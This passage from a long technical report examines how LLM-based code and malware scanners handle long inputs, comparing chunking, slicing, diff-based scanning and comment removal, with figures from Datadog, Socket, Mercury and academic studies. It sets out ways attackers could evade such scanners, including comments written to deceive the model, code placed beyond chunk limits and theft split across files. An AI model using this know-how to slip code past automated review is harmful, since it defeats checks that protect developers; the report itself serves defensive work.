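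Datadog did not break down any of these results by the size of the change or publish a comparison with chunking switched off. The results show that a scanner with chunking can do well on ordinary traffic, most of which may fit into a single chunk, but they provide little evidence about the large changes for which Datadog added chunking.

### What chunking repairs

Chunking most obviously helps with inputs that are too long for the context window. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, 63 of the 250 malicious repositories were too long for the model, and 24 still did not fit when only the files with sensitive calls were sent. A scanner that split these repositories into chunks could have sent the model all of their code.

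Shorter requests also reduce dilution. Sovrano and colleagues split their 794 vulnerable files at line breaks into pieces of at most 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters. With the best size for each model and type of flaw, the models found on average 37% more flaws than in whole files. GPT-4's detection rate rose from about 24% to 40% for cross-site scripting, but only from 60% to 66% for path traversal.

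The best chunk size varied a lot. Five of the six models found the most cross-site scripting flaws when the code was split into 500-character chunks, shorter than a typical function. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did best on path traversal with 6,500-character chunks. Sovrano and colleagues chose the best sizes using the same files on which they measured the gain, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new files.

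Splitting can even let a weaker model beat a stronger one. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this result on general tasks. In one, models had to find, for example, the second-smallest number in a list of 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o was right 33% of the time when it read the whole list, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini 11%. When the list was split into 4,000-token pieces and a final call merged the answers, GPT-4o mini was right 55% of the time.

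Smaller chunks lowered scores when the models had to work out which character was speaking in a long dialogue. Llama 3.1 70B scored 17% with 64,000-token chunks but only 4% with 1,000-token chunks, because the clues were spread across the text. Xu and colleagues separate the losses into those caused by long inputs, by connections broken in the split, and by mistakes in merging. Chunking reduces the first loss but adds the other two. The losses compound, so a system that keeps 90% of its performance at each of the three points keeps 73% overall.

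### More chunks mean more false alarms

BewAIre's rule of keeping the most severe verdict makes sense for malware, because a majority vote would let 99 harmless chunks outvote the malicious one. But the same rule lets a single mistake condemn the whole input. If the model wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability *f*, and the mistakes are independent, the scanner flags a benign input of *n* chunks with probability

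1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Chunks | *f* = 0.03% | *f* = 0.3% | *f* = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The 0.03% column uses BewAIre's published rate, which is for whole pull requests, not chunks. At that rate, 10,000 benign pull requests a week would produce about three false alarms. If 100 of them had 100 chunks each, those 100 would add about three more. To keep the rate for a 100-chunk input at 0.03%, the model could wrongly flag only about three chunks in a million.

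Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misjudges one module of a library may misjudge neighbouring modules for the same reason. When mistakes cluster in a few inputs, more of the other inputs have none, so for a given *f* the true rate can be well below the formula's result. It cannot exceed *n* × *f*, which is 3% for 100 chunks and 30% for 1,000 in the first column.

A bigger weakness of the formula is that *f* depends on where the scanner cuts the code. Sovrano and colleagues found that most of the false alarms in their chunked files came from lost context. For example, every model flagged a database query built from user input because the code that made the input safe was in another chunk. Smaller chunks therefore increase *n* and, at least for some flaws, *f*.

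A scanner can offset the extra false alarms with a higher threshold for a malicious verdict. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, gave each npm package the score of its highest-scoring piece and called it malicious at 0.8 or above. When they compared thresholds on excerpts of selected code, about 40% of flagged packages were benign at 0.5, compared with 4% at 0.8. At 0.9, they missed more malicious packages.

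The same study is one of the few to test plain splitting on malware. A small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, caught 55.5% of malicious packages when they were cut into 500-token pieces, and 72.9% when it received only code that connects a source of data to a sink. The paper's slightly inconsistent figures imply that, with plain splitting, the model also flagged between 7% and 11% of benign packages. The test favoured selected code, because Nguyen and colleagues left out every package from which their tool could not extract such code. They also did not try larger pieces, although the model could read 16,000 tokens at a time. The average package had about 163,000 tokens, which makes 326 pieces of 500 tokens but only 11 of 16,000.

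Datadog later added a second stage, described in *From single pull requests to full software packages* by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues. A cheap model reads every chunk, and an agent with a stronger model investigates only the inputs that the first model flags. On 690 test changes, the agent reduced false alarms from 17 to 0. Those 17 imply a first-stage false-alarm rate of at least 2.5%, the rate used in the last column of the table.

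A false alarm in the first stage sends the package to the agent, which costs money but doesn't annoy developers. Datadog estimates an average cost of 7.2 cents for a package of 87,000 tokens, assuming that 5% of packages go to the agent regardless of size. A package of that size costs about 72 cents if it goes to the agent. If the filter flags large packages more often because they have more chunks, their average cost will be higher than the estimate.

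### When no single chunk looks suspicious

Splitting code into chunks can hide a theft that spans several files. For example, one file in a weather program might read the user's city from a settings file and store it in a shared object, which another file, several chunks away, sends to a server. This program is harmless, and a model that reads either file alone has no reason to object. But if the settings file also contains a password and the first file copies everything in it, the program sends the password too. Reading settings and sending an object to a server are both still normal, so a model can detect the theft only if it knows that the object contains the password.

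If the model classifies both chunks as benign, taking the most severe verdict still gives benign. No other way of combining the two verdicts would help, because the harmless program and the harmful one produce the same pair. To distinguish them, the scanner has to pass on more than verdicts or put both pieces of code in the same request.

Vulnerabilities can also depend on distant code, as with the libgit2 flaw, which involved functions in two files. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives another example, in which a counter is defined in one file and used in concurrent operations elsewhere.

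### Overlap, structure and summaries

The simplest repair is overlap, in which each chunk repeats the end of the one before. This can keep a short function whole when the scanner would otherwise cut it in half, but it can't connect the two files of the weather program if they are far apart. Adding 1,000 tokens of overlap to each 4,000-token chunk also makes the model read about 25% more text.

Xu and colleagues found little benefit from overlap in general tasks. With 1,000 tokens of overlap between 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score for answering questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while its score for summaries rose from 0.24 to 0.25. Its score on the dialogue task, where the clues were far apart, stayed at 0.07. These inputs were mostly prose. Overlap could be more useful for code, because cutting a function in half may do more damage than cutting a paragraph.

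A scanner can avoid many bad cuts by following the structure of the program. CASHEWS, a tool built by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, parses a long file into a tree of functions and other statements. It groups neighbouring top-level statements until they reach a target size, and splits a statement only if it is too long by itself. It also recognises the markers that six common bundlers leave in their output, so it can separate a bundle into its original modules. A scanner can then reuse its verdict on a library module it has read before, which saves money and avoids the risk of a new false alarm.

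Splitting code without breaking up functions can still put related functions in different chunks. *CodeCrucible*, a vulnerability scanner from the payments company Block, splits a repository only if it does not fit into one request. It then groups files that import one another and copies a few small shared files into several chunks. Each chunk also includes short summaries of related files in other chunks.

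Summaries could reveal the connection in the weather program, but only if they mention the right detail. A summary that says "Reads the user's settings", for example, leaves out the password. Block says its approach works better than naive chunking but gives no measurements comparing them, and it calls the approach "a heuristic substitute for true global context".

Mercury's *Beyond agentic security scanning* (2026) describes a more thorough method. The financial technology company wanted to find web routes (addresses at which its software accepts requests) that let users see other people's data. For each route, a program used the compiler's records to collect into one file the functions that the route could reach, directly or through other functions. It left out some code, such as logging, that rarely affected the answer. The program copied shared functions into the file for each route that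 used them, which kept the path from the user's request to the protected data in one file. Half of these files had no more than about 18,600 tokens, and 99% had no more than about 214,000.

Mercury scanned more than 1,200 routes for $178.90. The model flagged 13.6% of them, and about half of those had a real problem or code that Mercury was willing to change. Most of the false alarms came from poor reasoning or a misunderstanding of Mercury's business, whereas in Sovrano and colleagues' experiment most came from missing context. This difference is encouraging, but Mercury did not report how many flaws the scan missed.

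The method would also be harder to apply to malware. Mercury was reading its own Haskell code and could use the compiler to find which functions call which. A malicious JavaScript package can be written to work out the name of a function or module only when it runs, so a tool that follows calls in the source code may not be able to tell what is being called.

### Can a final call put the pieces together?

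A final call to the model can combine evidence from several chunks if the earlier calls have kept it. In Xu and colleagues' number task, the model has to find the second-smallest number in a list. If each call returns only the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the final call may never receive the answer, because the second-smallest number in the whole list may be the smallest in its chunk. The researchers had a model rewrite the instructions so that each call returned the two smallest numbers in its chunk, which is always enough to find the answer.

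For malware, the equivalent would be to have each call report what data the code reads, where it stores the data and what it sends, even if everything looks harmless. The final call could then identify the object containing the password as the one sent to the server. But there is no guarantee like the one for numbers, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. In a package with hundreds of chunks, the reports could also become another long input.

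Block's CodeCrucible instead uses its final review to check existing findings. It merges duplicates, then asks the model to check the remaining findings, showing it only the files that each one mentions. This can remove false alarms, but it can't find a problem that the model didn't report when scanning the chunks.

Block's test on Copy Fail, a 2026 vulnerability in Linux's encryption code, shows how hard it is to trace a flaw from its origin to the damage it causes. CodeCrucible missed the flaw in several attempts. Block then gave it the hint that the original discoverers had given their model. The scanner found, in seven minutes and for $9, that the code accepted memory pages without checking that it was allowed to write to them. It missed the sink, in this case a harmful write, and reported that confirming the damage would require code outside the file under review. Block does not say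 whether chunking had separated the missing check from the harmful write, so the test can't show how much chunking contributed to the miss.

The most direct comparison on a security task comes from Doutre and colleagues, who tried several ways for the agent in BewAIre's second stage to handle long packages. They used only malicious packages and combined the share of correct verdicts with the share of runs that finished without an error:

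| What the agent receives | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole package, or an error if it is too long | 94.1% |
| Input from the first stage's chunking method | 93.7% |
| New chunks sized for the agent, with any malicious chunk deciding the verdict | 94.9% |
| A map of the package and a tool for opening parts of files | 95.2% |

When the agent failed on a package that was too long, the scanner used the first stage's verdict. Better chunking helped a little, mainly by preventing errors, and the map did best and cost less. The differences are small, and Datadog did not publish the number of packages, so some of them could be due to chance. The test also had no benign packages, so it could not measure false positives, the main drawback of letting any one chunk decide.

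In all four versions, the agent investigates only if the first stage finds something suspicious, and the first stage still reads long inputs in chunks. If an attacker divides the harmful behaviour so that every chunk looks benign, the agent never starts, even when it could have connected the pieces.

### Why the limits leave something unread

A scanner that keeps splitting an input until every chunk fits in the context window would let an attacker decide how much work the scanner does. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore require every step of CASHEWS to have a limit on its time, memory and output. BewAIre likewise stops at a certain depth and number of chunks. If the model takes 10 seconds per chunk, 64 chunks take almost 11 minutes in sequence. Reading them in parallel, as the agent in Datadog's later tests did, takes less time but doesn't reduce the cost.

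Any limit on splitting depth leaves some code unscanned if the input is long enough. Splitting to a depth of *d* produces at most 2^*d* pieces, so a depth of six allows 64. If each piece holds 100,000 tokens, the scanner can cover at most 6.4 million tokens. The largest package that Nguyen and colleagues measured had 15.8 million.

Uneven cuts reduce the size of the diff a scanner can handle at a given depth. In the example with three files, the first cut separated only the last 60,000 tokens of the 300,000-token diff. A second round would split the remaining 240,000 into two pieces of 120,000, which are still too long to send, even though a depth of two can in theory handle four pieces of 100,000. A limit on total tokens is easier to predict than a limit on depth, because it does not depend on how the attacker arranges the files.

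If the scanner always reads chunks in the same order and stops after 64, an attacker who learns or guesses the rule can put the harmful code in the 65th. If it reads them in random order instead, the attacker can't know which chunks it will skip. The scanner would then have an 80% chance of reading any particular chunk in an 80-chunk package, but the attacker can reduce that to 10% by lengthening the package to 640 chunks.

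Taking the most severe chunk verdict as the overall verdict can hide the fact that the model never read one of the chunks. The unread chunk has no verdict, so if the other 64 are benign, the overall verdict is benign. CodeCrucible warns when it skips a file that is too large, so whoever runs the scan can decide what to do with it. Datadog does not say what BewAIre reports when it reaches a limit.

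## Can a scanner pick out the relevant code before the model reads it?

A scanner can often shorten a long file by selecting part of the code for the model to read. In the best-documented test, this reduced the number of malicious long files the scanner missed by roughly a quarter to a half. Chunking, by contrast, sends the model all the code in several requests. Selection saves money and reduces distraction, but the model can't judge code that the selector leaves out, and an attacker can try to write malicious code that the selector will leave out.

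The test comes from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who developed CASHEWS. Their employer, Socket, funded the work, and its staff labelled the packages in the test set, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

### How CASHEWS shortens a file

CASHEWS first tries to undo obfuscation. It parses the file and looks for patterns it can reverse, such as encoded text. It repeats this until nothing changes or it has done 20 rounds, because reversing one pattern can expose another. For example, joining the pieces of a split string may reveal encoded text, which the tool can then decode. If a program needs its own start-up code to decode its strings, CASHEWS runs only that part, in an isolated environment with limits on time and memory.

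Next, the tool splits the file into units, which can be modules from a bundle or strings that contain JavaScript. CASHEWS found units in 244 of the 512 files over 25,000 tokens. Those 244 files had an average of 83 modules, and one had 2,840. The median unit was only about 250 tokens long.

The third step is slicing, which keeps only the statements that can affect a sink. CASHEWS first removes functions the program can never reach. It then works backwards from each sink and from the functions the file makes available to other programs. When it can't tell which function a call will run, it keeps all the likely candidates, which makes the slice longer but less likely to omit something important.

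Finally, CASHEWS shortens long names and values. It replaces a very long variable name with one like `var_1`, cuts the middle out of long strings and lists, and notes how much it removed. It keeps the beginning and end of a long web address because the model may need to see where the program sends data. The output contains none of the original comments.

### A small example of slicing

Suppose a harmless note-taking program contains these lines:

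```
1  const font = "Georgia";
2  const version = "2.1";
3  const online = true;
4  const address = "https://notes.example/latest?v=" + version;
5  drawPage(font);
6  if (online) {
7    fetch(address);
8  }
```

The sink is `fetch` on line 7, which sends a request over the network. The call uses `address`, so the slicer keeps line 4. That line uses `version`, so the slicer also keeps line 2. The request happens only if the condition on line 6 is true, so the slicer keeps lines 6 and 8, along with line 3, which sets `online`.

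Nothing on lines 1 or 5 affects the request. If `drawPage` only draws text on the screen, the slicer drops both lines and the code of `drawPage`, which could be thousands of lines long. The remaining code shows that the program sends its version number to a server, but not that it displays notes, so the model has less information for judging whether the request is normal.

### What did CASHEWS gain on long files?

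Shortening the files did not make all of them fit. In five of the six combinations of scanner and model, it raised coverage of the long files from about 70% to 78.5%. For files that were still too long, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues added a fallback that ranks the units by how many sinks and sources of sensitive data they contain, then sends the top three to the model in separate requests. With the fallback, coverage reached 98.8% to 100%.

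The table compares the false-negative rates before and after the full treatment. The rates for shorter files are calculated from the paper's results for long files and for all files.

| Scanner and model | Long files, before | Long files, after | Shorter files, before | Shorter files, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, GPT-5 nano | 36.7% | 21.1% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Single call, GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 19.3% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
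| Single call, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5 nano | 30.1% | 16.3% | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.3% | 20.5% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Multi-stage, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.4% | 22.3% | 8.4% | 9.1% |

DeepSeek in the single-call scanner improved the most, by 18.6 percentage points, missing 26 of the 166 malicious long files instead of 57. False alarms rose slightly in four of the six combinations. The largest increase was from 1.2% to 2.9% of benign long files, or from about 4 files to 10.

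Even at 100% coverage, the model may not have read all the code, because a file with hundreds of units counts as covered if the model received three of them. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that this cutoff caused the false negatives that the fallback introduced. In some large bundles, for example, the harmful unit ranked fourth, so the model never saw it.

CASHEWS seems to have helped mostly by letting the scanner read files that were previously too long, and only a little by reducing dilution in files that already fitted. The paper compares verdicts on the same inputs before and after processing. In the single-call scanner, CASHEWS turned 27 misses into detections but also turned 18 detections into misses, a net gain of nine across the three models. The small totals suggest that these comparisons cover only the long files. If so, the nine are a small part of the 83 additional detections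 the single-call scanner made with the full treatment.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also chose a score threshold of 0.5 because it gave the best net result in these comparisons. At 0.8, the multi-stage scanner gained 10 detections and lost 27.

### Which steps do the work?

Slicing removed surprisingly little from the long files. CASHEWS skipped it for 73% of them, often because the program was too complex to analyse within the tool's limits. Where slicing ran, it removed a median of 0.6% of the tokens. Shortening names and values changed 92% of the files and removed a median of 19% of the tokens, and at least 76% in the most affected tenth. It was also the fastest step, taking a median of 0.6 seconds.

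This suggests that a fairly simple tool could achieve much of the reduction in length. But Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured only each step's effect on length and time. They did not switch the steps off one at a time to see how detection changed, and a step that removes few tokens may still make the code much easier to understand.

Decoding did that in one package, whose file had only about 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek first classified the obfuscated code as a legitimate commercial library. After CASHEWS decoded it, DeepSeek detected that a function supposedly checking the user's licence sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address. In another package, CASHEWS could not decode a compressed program and removed most of it. DeepSeek's malware score rose from 0.3 to 0.9, perhaps because the line that executed the hidden program was easier to detect.

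CASHEWS took a median of 30 seconds per long file, and about three minutes for files over 250,000 tokens. That delay matters if a developer is waiting to install the package. In a cost model that includes processing, the tool cut the price of reading long files by 34.6%. The total bill can still rise once the fallback adds files that the scanner used to skip.

### Why CASHEWS should not process every file

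CASHEWS made every combination of scanner and model in the table worse at detecting malware in shorter files. The multi-stage scanner with GPT-5.6 Luna caught about 13 more malicious long files but missed about 101 more shorter ones. Its false-negative rate across all files rose from 9.5% to 13.1% with that model and from 10.5% to 14.1% with GPT-5 nano.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is mainly for large files and that using it on every file would harm detection, but they don't establish why. Models may treat obfuscation as a sign of malware, in which case cleaning up the code removes a useful clue. Slicing and abbreviation may also remove context that the model could easily have read in a short file.

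The obvious remedy is to use CASHEWS only on files above a certain length. The paper divides its files at 25,000 tokens but does not test other cutoffs, so the best one is unknown. The decision is harder for files that already fit in the window, because using CASHEWS on them risks losing detections the scanner would have made without it.

### Does slicing work better in other scanners?

Nguyen and colleagues used a stricter form of slicing in the test where selected code beat plain splitting. Their tool keeps a piece of code only if it can trace data from a known source, such as the user's settings, to a known sink. They also tried a looser method, which kept the statements that could run before a sink even if they didn't affect its data.

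The two kinds of slice were similar in length, averaging 403 and 379 tokens, but the model caught 72.9% of malicious packages with the stricter slices and 60.5% with the looser ones. Shorter input alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and the choice of code matters too. The paper reports 87.0% accuracy for the stricter method, 75.7% for the looser one and 75.4% for plain splitting. Accuracies calculated from its other figures are about 83%, 76% and 70%, but the methods rank in the same order.

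The test left out packages for which the stricter tool produced no slice, which were 44% of the malicious ones and 67% of the benign ones. The tool failed mainly because these packages build function calls while running or because the analysis took more than three minutes. If a scanner treated every empty slice as clean, it would catch only about 41% of the 2,600 malicious packages that the researchers tried to slice. They say packages with empty slices need further decoding or a test run in isolation.

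MalTotal, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues built for five programming languages, keeps more of the surrounding code by following calls up to three levels and including whole functions instead of single lines. In a test on 500 samples, whole functions gave an F1 score of 94.2%, compared with 86.5% for single lines. Whole functions also used more tokens, about 9,600 on average instead of 4,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model needs details such as loop conditions, starting values and comments to understand what a function does.

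The F1 score rose from 91.0% when following calls one level deep to 94.2% at three levels, then fell to 92.0% at five. The researchers chose three levels using these same samples, so the advantage may be slightly smaller on other samples.

MalTotal's slices also worked better than whole files, although the gain was modest. The researchers gave the model either slices or the complete suspicious files, one at a time:

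| Language | Malicious samples caught, whole files | Malicious samples caught, slices |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| Go | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Java | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 88.1% | 90.2% |

Slicing lowered precision, the share of flagged samples that are malicious, by about a point in Python and barely changed it in JavaScript, Go and PHP. The results are not broken down by file length, so they don't show whether the gain was larger in longer files, where dilution was worse.

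The cost savings were much larger. On 2,168 repositories, reading every source file would have taken 319 million tokens and cost $86.25. Sending only files with sensitive operations reduced the cost to $31.87, and slicing those files reduced it to $5.19. Parsing, slicing and the model's reading took about 140 seconds per project in total, compared with 252 seconds for reading everything.

Zhao and colleagues then used MalTotal to scan 120,000 repositories for $338. It flagged 1,553, and reviewers confirmed 564 of them as previously unknown malware. Another 502 were false alarms, often remote administration tools or system monitors, and 487 were openly labeled as security research or malware collections. Nobody reviewed the repositories that MalTotal passed, so the number of misses is unknown.

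### Scanning only what changed

When a package has an earlier version that the scanner trusts, the scanner can select the new code by comparing the two versions. Wyss and colleagues found that the output of an ordinary comparison was on average 78.8% smaller than the whole package. They reduced the input further by minifying the code, which removes differences in formatting, and by discarding stretches that also occurred in the previous version. The final input was 95.4% smaller than the package.

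The researchers' best model caught all 209 malicious samples and flagged only 8 of the 2,000 typical updates that they assumed were benign. This method doesn't need a list of sinks, so an attacker can't escape it by using an unusual operation. It also removes old library code from the input.

But 163 of the 209 malicious samples were separate packages that copied a well-known package and added malware, not real updates. The researchers found the original version of each by hand. A scanner checking a new clone would have to identify the original itself before comparing the two.

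The method also relies on the earlier version being safe. If the scanner wrongly passed one part of an attack last month, the comparison may leave that part out when the rest arrives. Even when the old code is harmless, the model may need it to understand what the new lines do. A new package has no earlier version to compare against.

Datadog compares package versions as well as running full scans. According to Doutre and colleagues, when an npm or PyPI package is upgraded, its system looks for the previous version and examines only the new code. If it can't find an earlier version, it continues with the new one alone. It also stores each verdict under the package's hash, so it doesn't scan an identical package again.

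### Can the scanner search for the right code?

A scanner can also retrieve code by similarity. It turns each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the code is about. It does the same for a query such as "code that collects passwords", then sends the model the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Picking out the relevant code first could work for a narrow question, but malware detection rarely starts with one. A search for code that sends data may return many legitimate network functions, and similar but irrelevant passages were more distracting than random ones in the *UNREAL* experiment. The search may also find the line that sends a password but miss the line that reads it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their methods with similarity search, so their results don't show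 whether it would do better or worse on the same malware.

An agent can change its search as it learns more. Datadog's agent did slightly better with a map of the package than with chunks. The map listed file paths, file sizes and the locations of functions and other named items, so the agent could choose which lines to open.

An agent can also collect evidence from outside the code. Doutre and colleagues describe a pull request with a command hidden in a file name. The first model flagged the command, and the agent then found that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers, which helped confirm that the change was an attack.

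Mercury argues against leaving the search to an agent. In its earlier tests, an agent might read an important helper function in one run and miss it in the next. When the answer changed, the team could not tell whether the cause was a better prompt or a different choice of files. Search results and failed leads also piled up in the context window. An agent could report a flaw that did not exist if it stopped before reaching the function that checks a user's permission.

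Assembling the code for each web route in advance kept the input the same, so the team could change the prompt and see the effect. The team tested prompts on old versions of its software with known vulnerabilities. When the model missed one, the team examined the model's reasoning and revised the prompt.

Mercury's program selected code by working forwards from the point where a request entered the software, whereas CASHEWS worked backwards from sinks. An unusual sink would therefore remain in the file as long as the program could follow the calls leading to it, but the file would also contain more irrelevant code.

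Mercury's case for assembling the context in advance is plausible for a company's own code, but Mercury published no direct comparison with an agent. Datadog tested agents on malicious packages but did not compare them with this method, so neither company's evidence shows which would miss less malware. Assembling the context in advance makes a scan easier to repeat and audit, while an agent can follow an unexpected lead.

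### Should the scanner remove comments?

Comments don't affect how a program runs, so removing them seems like an easy way to shorten the input and get rid of messages aimed at the model. Cloudflare recommends this as "trivial but highly effective". It also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones and, when a script is too long, prioritizing working code over boilerplate and libraries. Cloudflare's published results include no tests of these changes.

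*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) advises against removing comments. The study tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, with and without comments claiming that the code was safe. The comments did not significantly change any model's detection rate. Long comments on harmless sections, meant to draw attention away from the flaw, also had no measurable effect in a subset of 30 programs.

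Four commercial models then received programs from which the deceptive comments had been removed:

| Model | No comments originally | With deceptive comments | After removing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

Thornton concludes from DeepSeek's drop that weaker models lose helpful context when a scanner removes comments. The drop is weak evidence for this, since the removed comments were written to deceive the model, and DeepSeek only returned to its detection rate on code without comments. Accurate comments did seem to help it a little, raising detection from 89% to 92%, but some of them explicitly warned about the vulnerability.

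The first and last columns should also be nearly identical, because the model sees the code without comments both times, but they differ by up to five points. The removal test had about 290 runs per model, versus about 100 in the other columns, and probably included more of the easier programs. Most conditions ran only once, so chance may have contributed too. Differences of this size can't show whether removing comments helps or hurts.

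A scanner can resist misleading comments without discarding them. Thornton found that telling the models to treat comments as untrusted reduced misses caused by deceptive comments from 14 to 4. Scanning each program twice, with and without comments, and keeping every flaw found in either scan gave an overall detection rate of 96.1% but doubled the cost.

For long files, the stronger argument for removing comments is that it saves space. All of Thornton's programs were short, typically 15 to 60 lines, so their comments took up almost none of the context window. If comments make up most of a large file, removing them may make the code fit. A scanner could remove comments only when the file would otherwise be too long, although none of these studies tested that rule.

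### Can another tool tell the model where to look?

A scanner can keep the code intact and add a hint about which part to check. In Thornton's best-performing defence, a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it, looked for known vulnerability patterns. The model's prompt then included the tool's findings, their line numbers and an instruction to check whether the findings were correct. With these hints, the four models detected 96.9% of the vulnerabilities overall, compared with 92% to 94% for each model without hints.

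The test was unusually favourable to hints because static-analysis tools could detect every vulnerability in it, so a correct hint was always available. The programs were also not long enough to test whether hints help with length, and none were harmless, so the test could not measure false alarms. In a large repository, a static tool may flag hundreds of harmless lines, and a model that relies too heavily on those findings could repeat the mistakes. The 96.9% may also include a disproportionate number of easier programs, as in the test of comment removal.

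Even so, hints have a clear advantage over slicing. If a hint points the model to the wrong place, the model can still read the rest of the code, whereas a slicer that makes the same mistake may remove the malware.

Datadog uses a narrower kind of hint. The first model in its scanner mistook web addresses resembling Datadog's own for legitimate ones, so Doutre and colleagues added a program that extracts every domain name from the input and compares each with a list of likely imitations. The scanner then passes any match to the model, which could not reliably identify the imitations itself. The check works the same way however long the file is.

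### What if the attacker targets the selector?

An attacker who can make the selector discard the harmful code doesn't need to deceive the model. Lists of sinks are an obvious weakness, because a slicer may keep harmless code that uses a listed operation and drop malware in the same file that uses an unlisted one. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that this could work against CASHEWS, but they did not test it.

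CASHEWS found no known sink in 125 of the 2,442 malicious files, or about 5%. It kept the original code for these files, whereas a slicer that returned only what it found would have sent the model little or nothing.

Longer lists of sensitive functions help. Nguyen and colleagues used 256 functions, while Zhao and colleagues collected 2,147 across five languages. MalTotal also uses a model to decide whether functions from outside libraries are sensitive. It examined 27,746 and added 694 to the list. Without this step, the share of malicious samples MalTotal caught fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the language. Attackers can still look for an operation that nobody has listed.

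An attacker can also hide a sink behind several layers of indirect references. MalTotal does not trace long chains of them, because that would be too slow for millions of repositories. Zhao and colleagues consider this acceptable because the tool caught about 90% of malicious samples on average. But the people who wrote those samples had no reason to evade MalTotal, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect code from attackers who know how it works.

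Attackers can also exploit the shortening of values, because a long string may contain code that the program later extracts and runs. If that code is in the part CASHEWS cuts out, the model receives only the harmless-looking ends. The tool could keep strings that might contain code, but attackers could then use such strings to lengthen the input or carry instructions to the model. They could also manipulate the fallback's ranking, because it counts operations in code they control.

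Noirot Ferrand and colleagues give two main replies to these objections. The first is that CASHEWS keeps the original code when a reduction looks unsafe. It rejects a slice if, for example, it finds no sink, can't follow a reference to another file, or detects that the program may create and run new code. It also rejects a slice that would remove a path from sensitive data to another sink.

Second, CASHEWS puts a hard limit on every step. When it reaches a limit, it skips the step or accepts a partial result and continues with the file. An attacker who writes a very complex program can therefore push CASHEWS to its limits on a file, but not past them.

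These safeguards bring back the original problem when the file is too long for the model. The slicer's complexity limits stopped it on 239 of the 512 long files, and 176 of those were benign, so exceeding the limits does not necessarily make a file suspicious. An attacker could exceed them deliberately with a file that looks much like an ordinary large bundle. The scanner would then have to rely on the other three steps and, if the file was still too long, on the three units that the fallback selects.

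## What should a scanner do with code it has not read?

When a scanner leaves code unread, the safest course is to report the gap and send the code to another check. Several products report gaps, but a skipped or unfinished review can still count as a pass.

### What do products leave out now?

Copilot code review from GitHub and the review tool CodeRabbit comment on pull requests, as does the smaller product that Qodex's *Limits and caveats* describes. Anthropic's Claude Code and the tool in Roo Code's *read_file* are coding agents. Code Insight, the subject of VirusTotal's *What type of files are supported by code insight?*, uses a language model to explain suspicious files. All of them document limits:

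| Product | What it leaves out | Where the gap appears |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot code review | Dependency files such as package.json, logs, SVG images | Product documentation |
| CodeRabbit | Minified files and bundles, recognised by file name | A list of ignored files in the review |
| Qodex | Changes beyond 200 KB (about 50,000 tokens) | A notice to the model and a footer for the user |
| Claude Code | Anything beyond 25,000 tokens in one default read | A notice or error message to the model |
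| Roo Code | Lines after roughly the first 500, unless the model asks for a range | A notice to the model |
| Code Insight | Files over 1 MB (about 250,000 tokens) and close copies of earlier files | Product documentation |

Copilot's exclusion of package.json is risky because a pull request could add an installation script there without Copilot reviewing it. A feature in preview also lets teams count Copilot's approval towards the number a pull request needs. GitHub does not document whether an unreviewed file prevents Copilot from approving.

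CodeRabbit's filter has a similar weakness, since whoever opens a pull request chooses the file names. The company says each review lists the files its default rules skipped, but its settings reference shows that an option to post "ignored files" is off by default.

The review tool Qodo shortens large pull requests by dropping blocks of changes that only delete lines. If one of those deletions removed a password check, the model would not receive that change.

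Some products have loosened their size limits. Copilot refused pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines until GitHub (2026) removed the limit in August. VirusTotal (2023) attributed its size limit for PowerShell scripts to the number of tokens a model could take. VirusTotal (2025) later described a condensed version of a compiled program that fits into a single request whatever the program's size. But to fit a fixed window, the condensed version has to omit more as the program grows, so a product without a size limit may still leave code unread.

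The coding agents tell the model when it has received only part of a file. The model can then ask for the rest, but it may not do so, and the user may see only its final answer. For its older models, Claude Code doesn't count a partial read as having read the file, so the model can't edit it yet. A scanner could likewise require a full read before it calls a file clean.

A gap is worse when the model gets no notice of it. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when the search pattern was invalid, even if the files contained the text. A model investigating a package could have concluded that the suspicious code wasn't there.

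### Should unread code pass?

On GitHub, a team can require a check to pass before anyone merges a pull request. But GitHub treats "skipped" and "neutral" results as passing, and a skipped job reports its status as "Success", according to GitHub's page on status checks. A required scanner can therefore let through a change it never examined.

CodeRabbit fails open by default. If an error stops a review, CodeRabbit marks its GitHub check as neutral. On other platforms, it posts a simpler status, which it marks as successful even when it has skipped the review or reached a rate limit. A team can make errors block merging, but rate-limited reviews never count as failures. However, CodeRabbit withholds its own automatic approval when a required risk assessment is missing or out of date.

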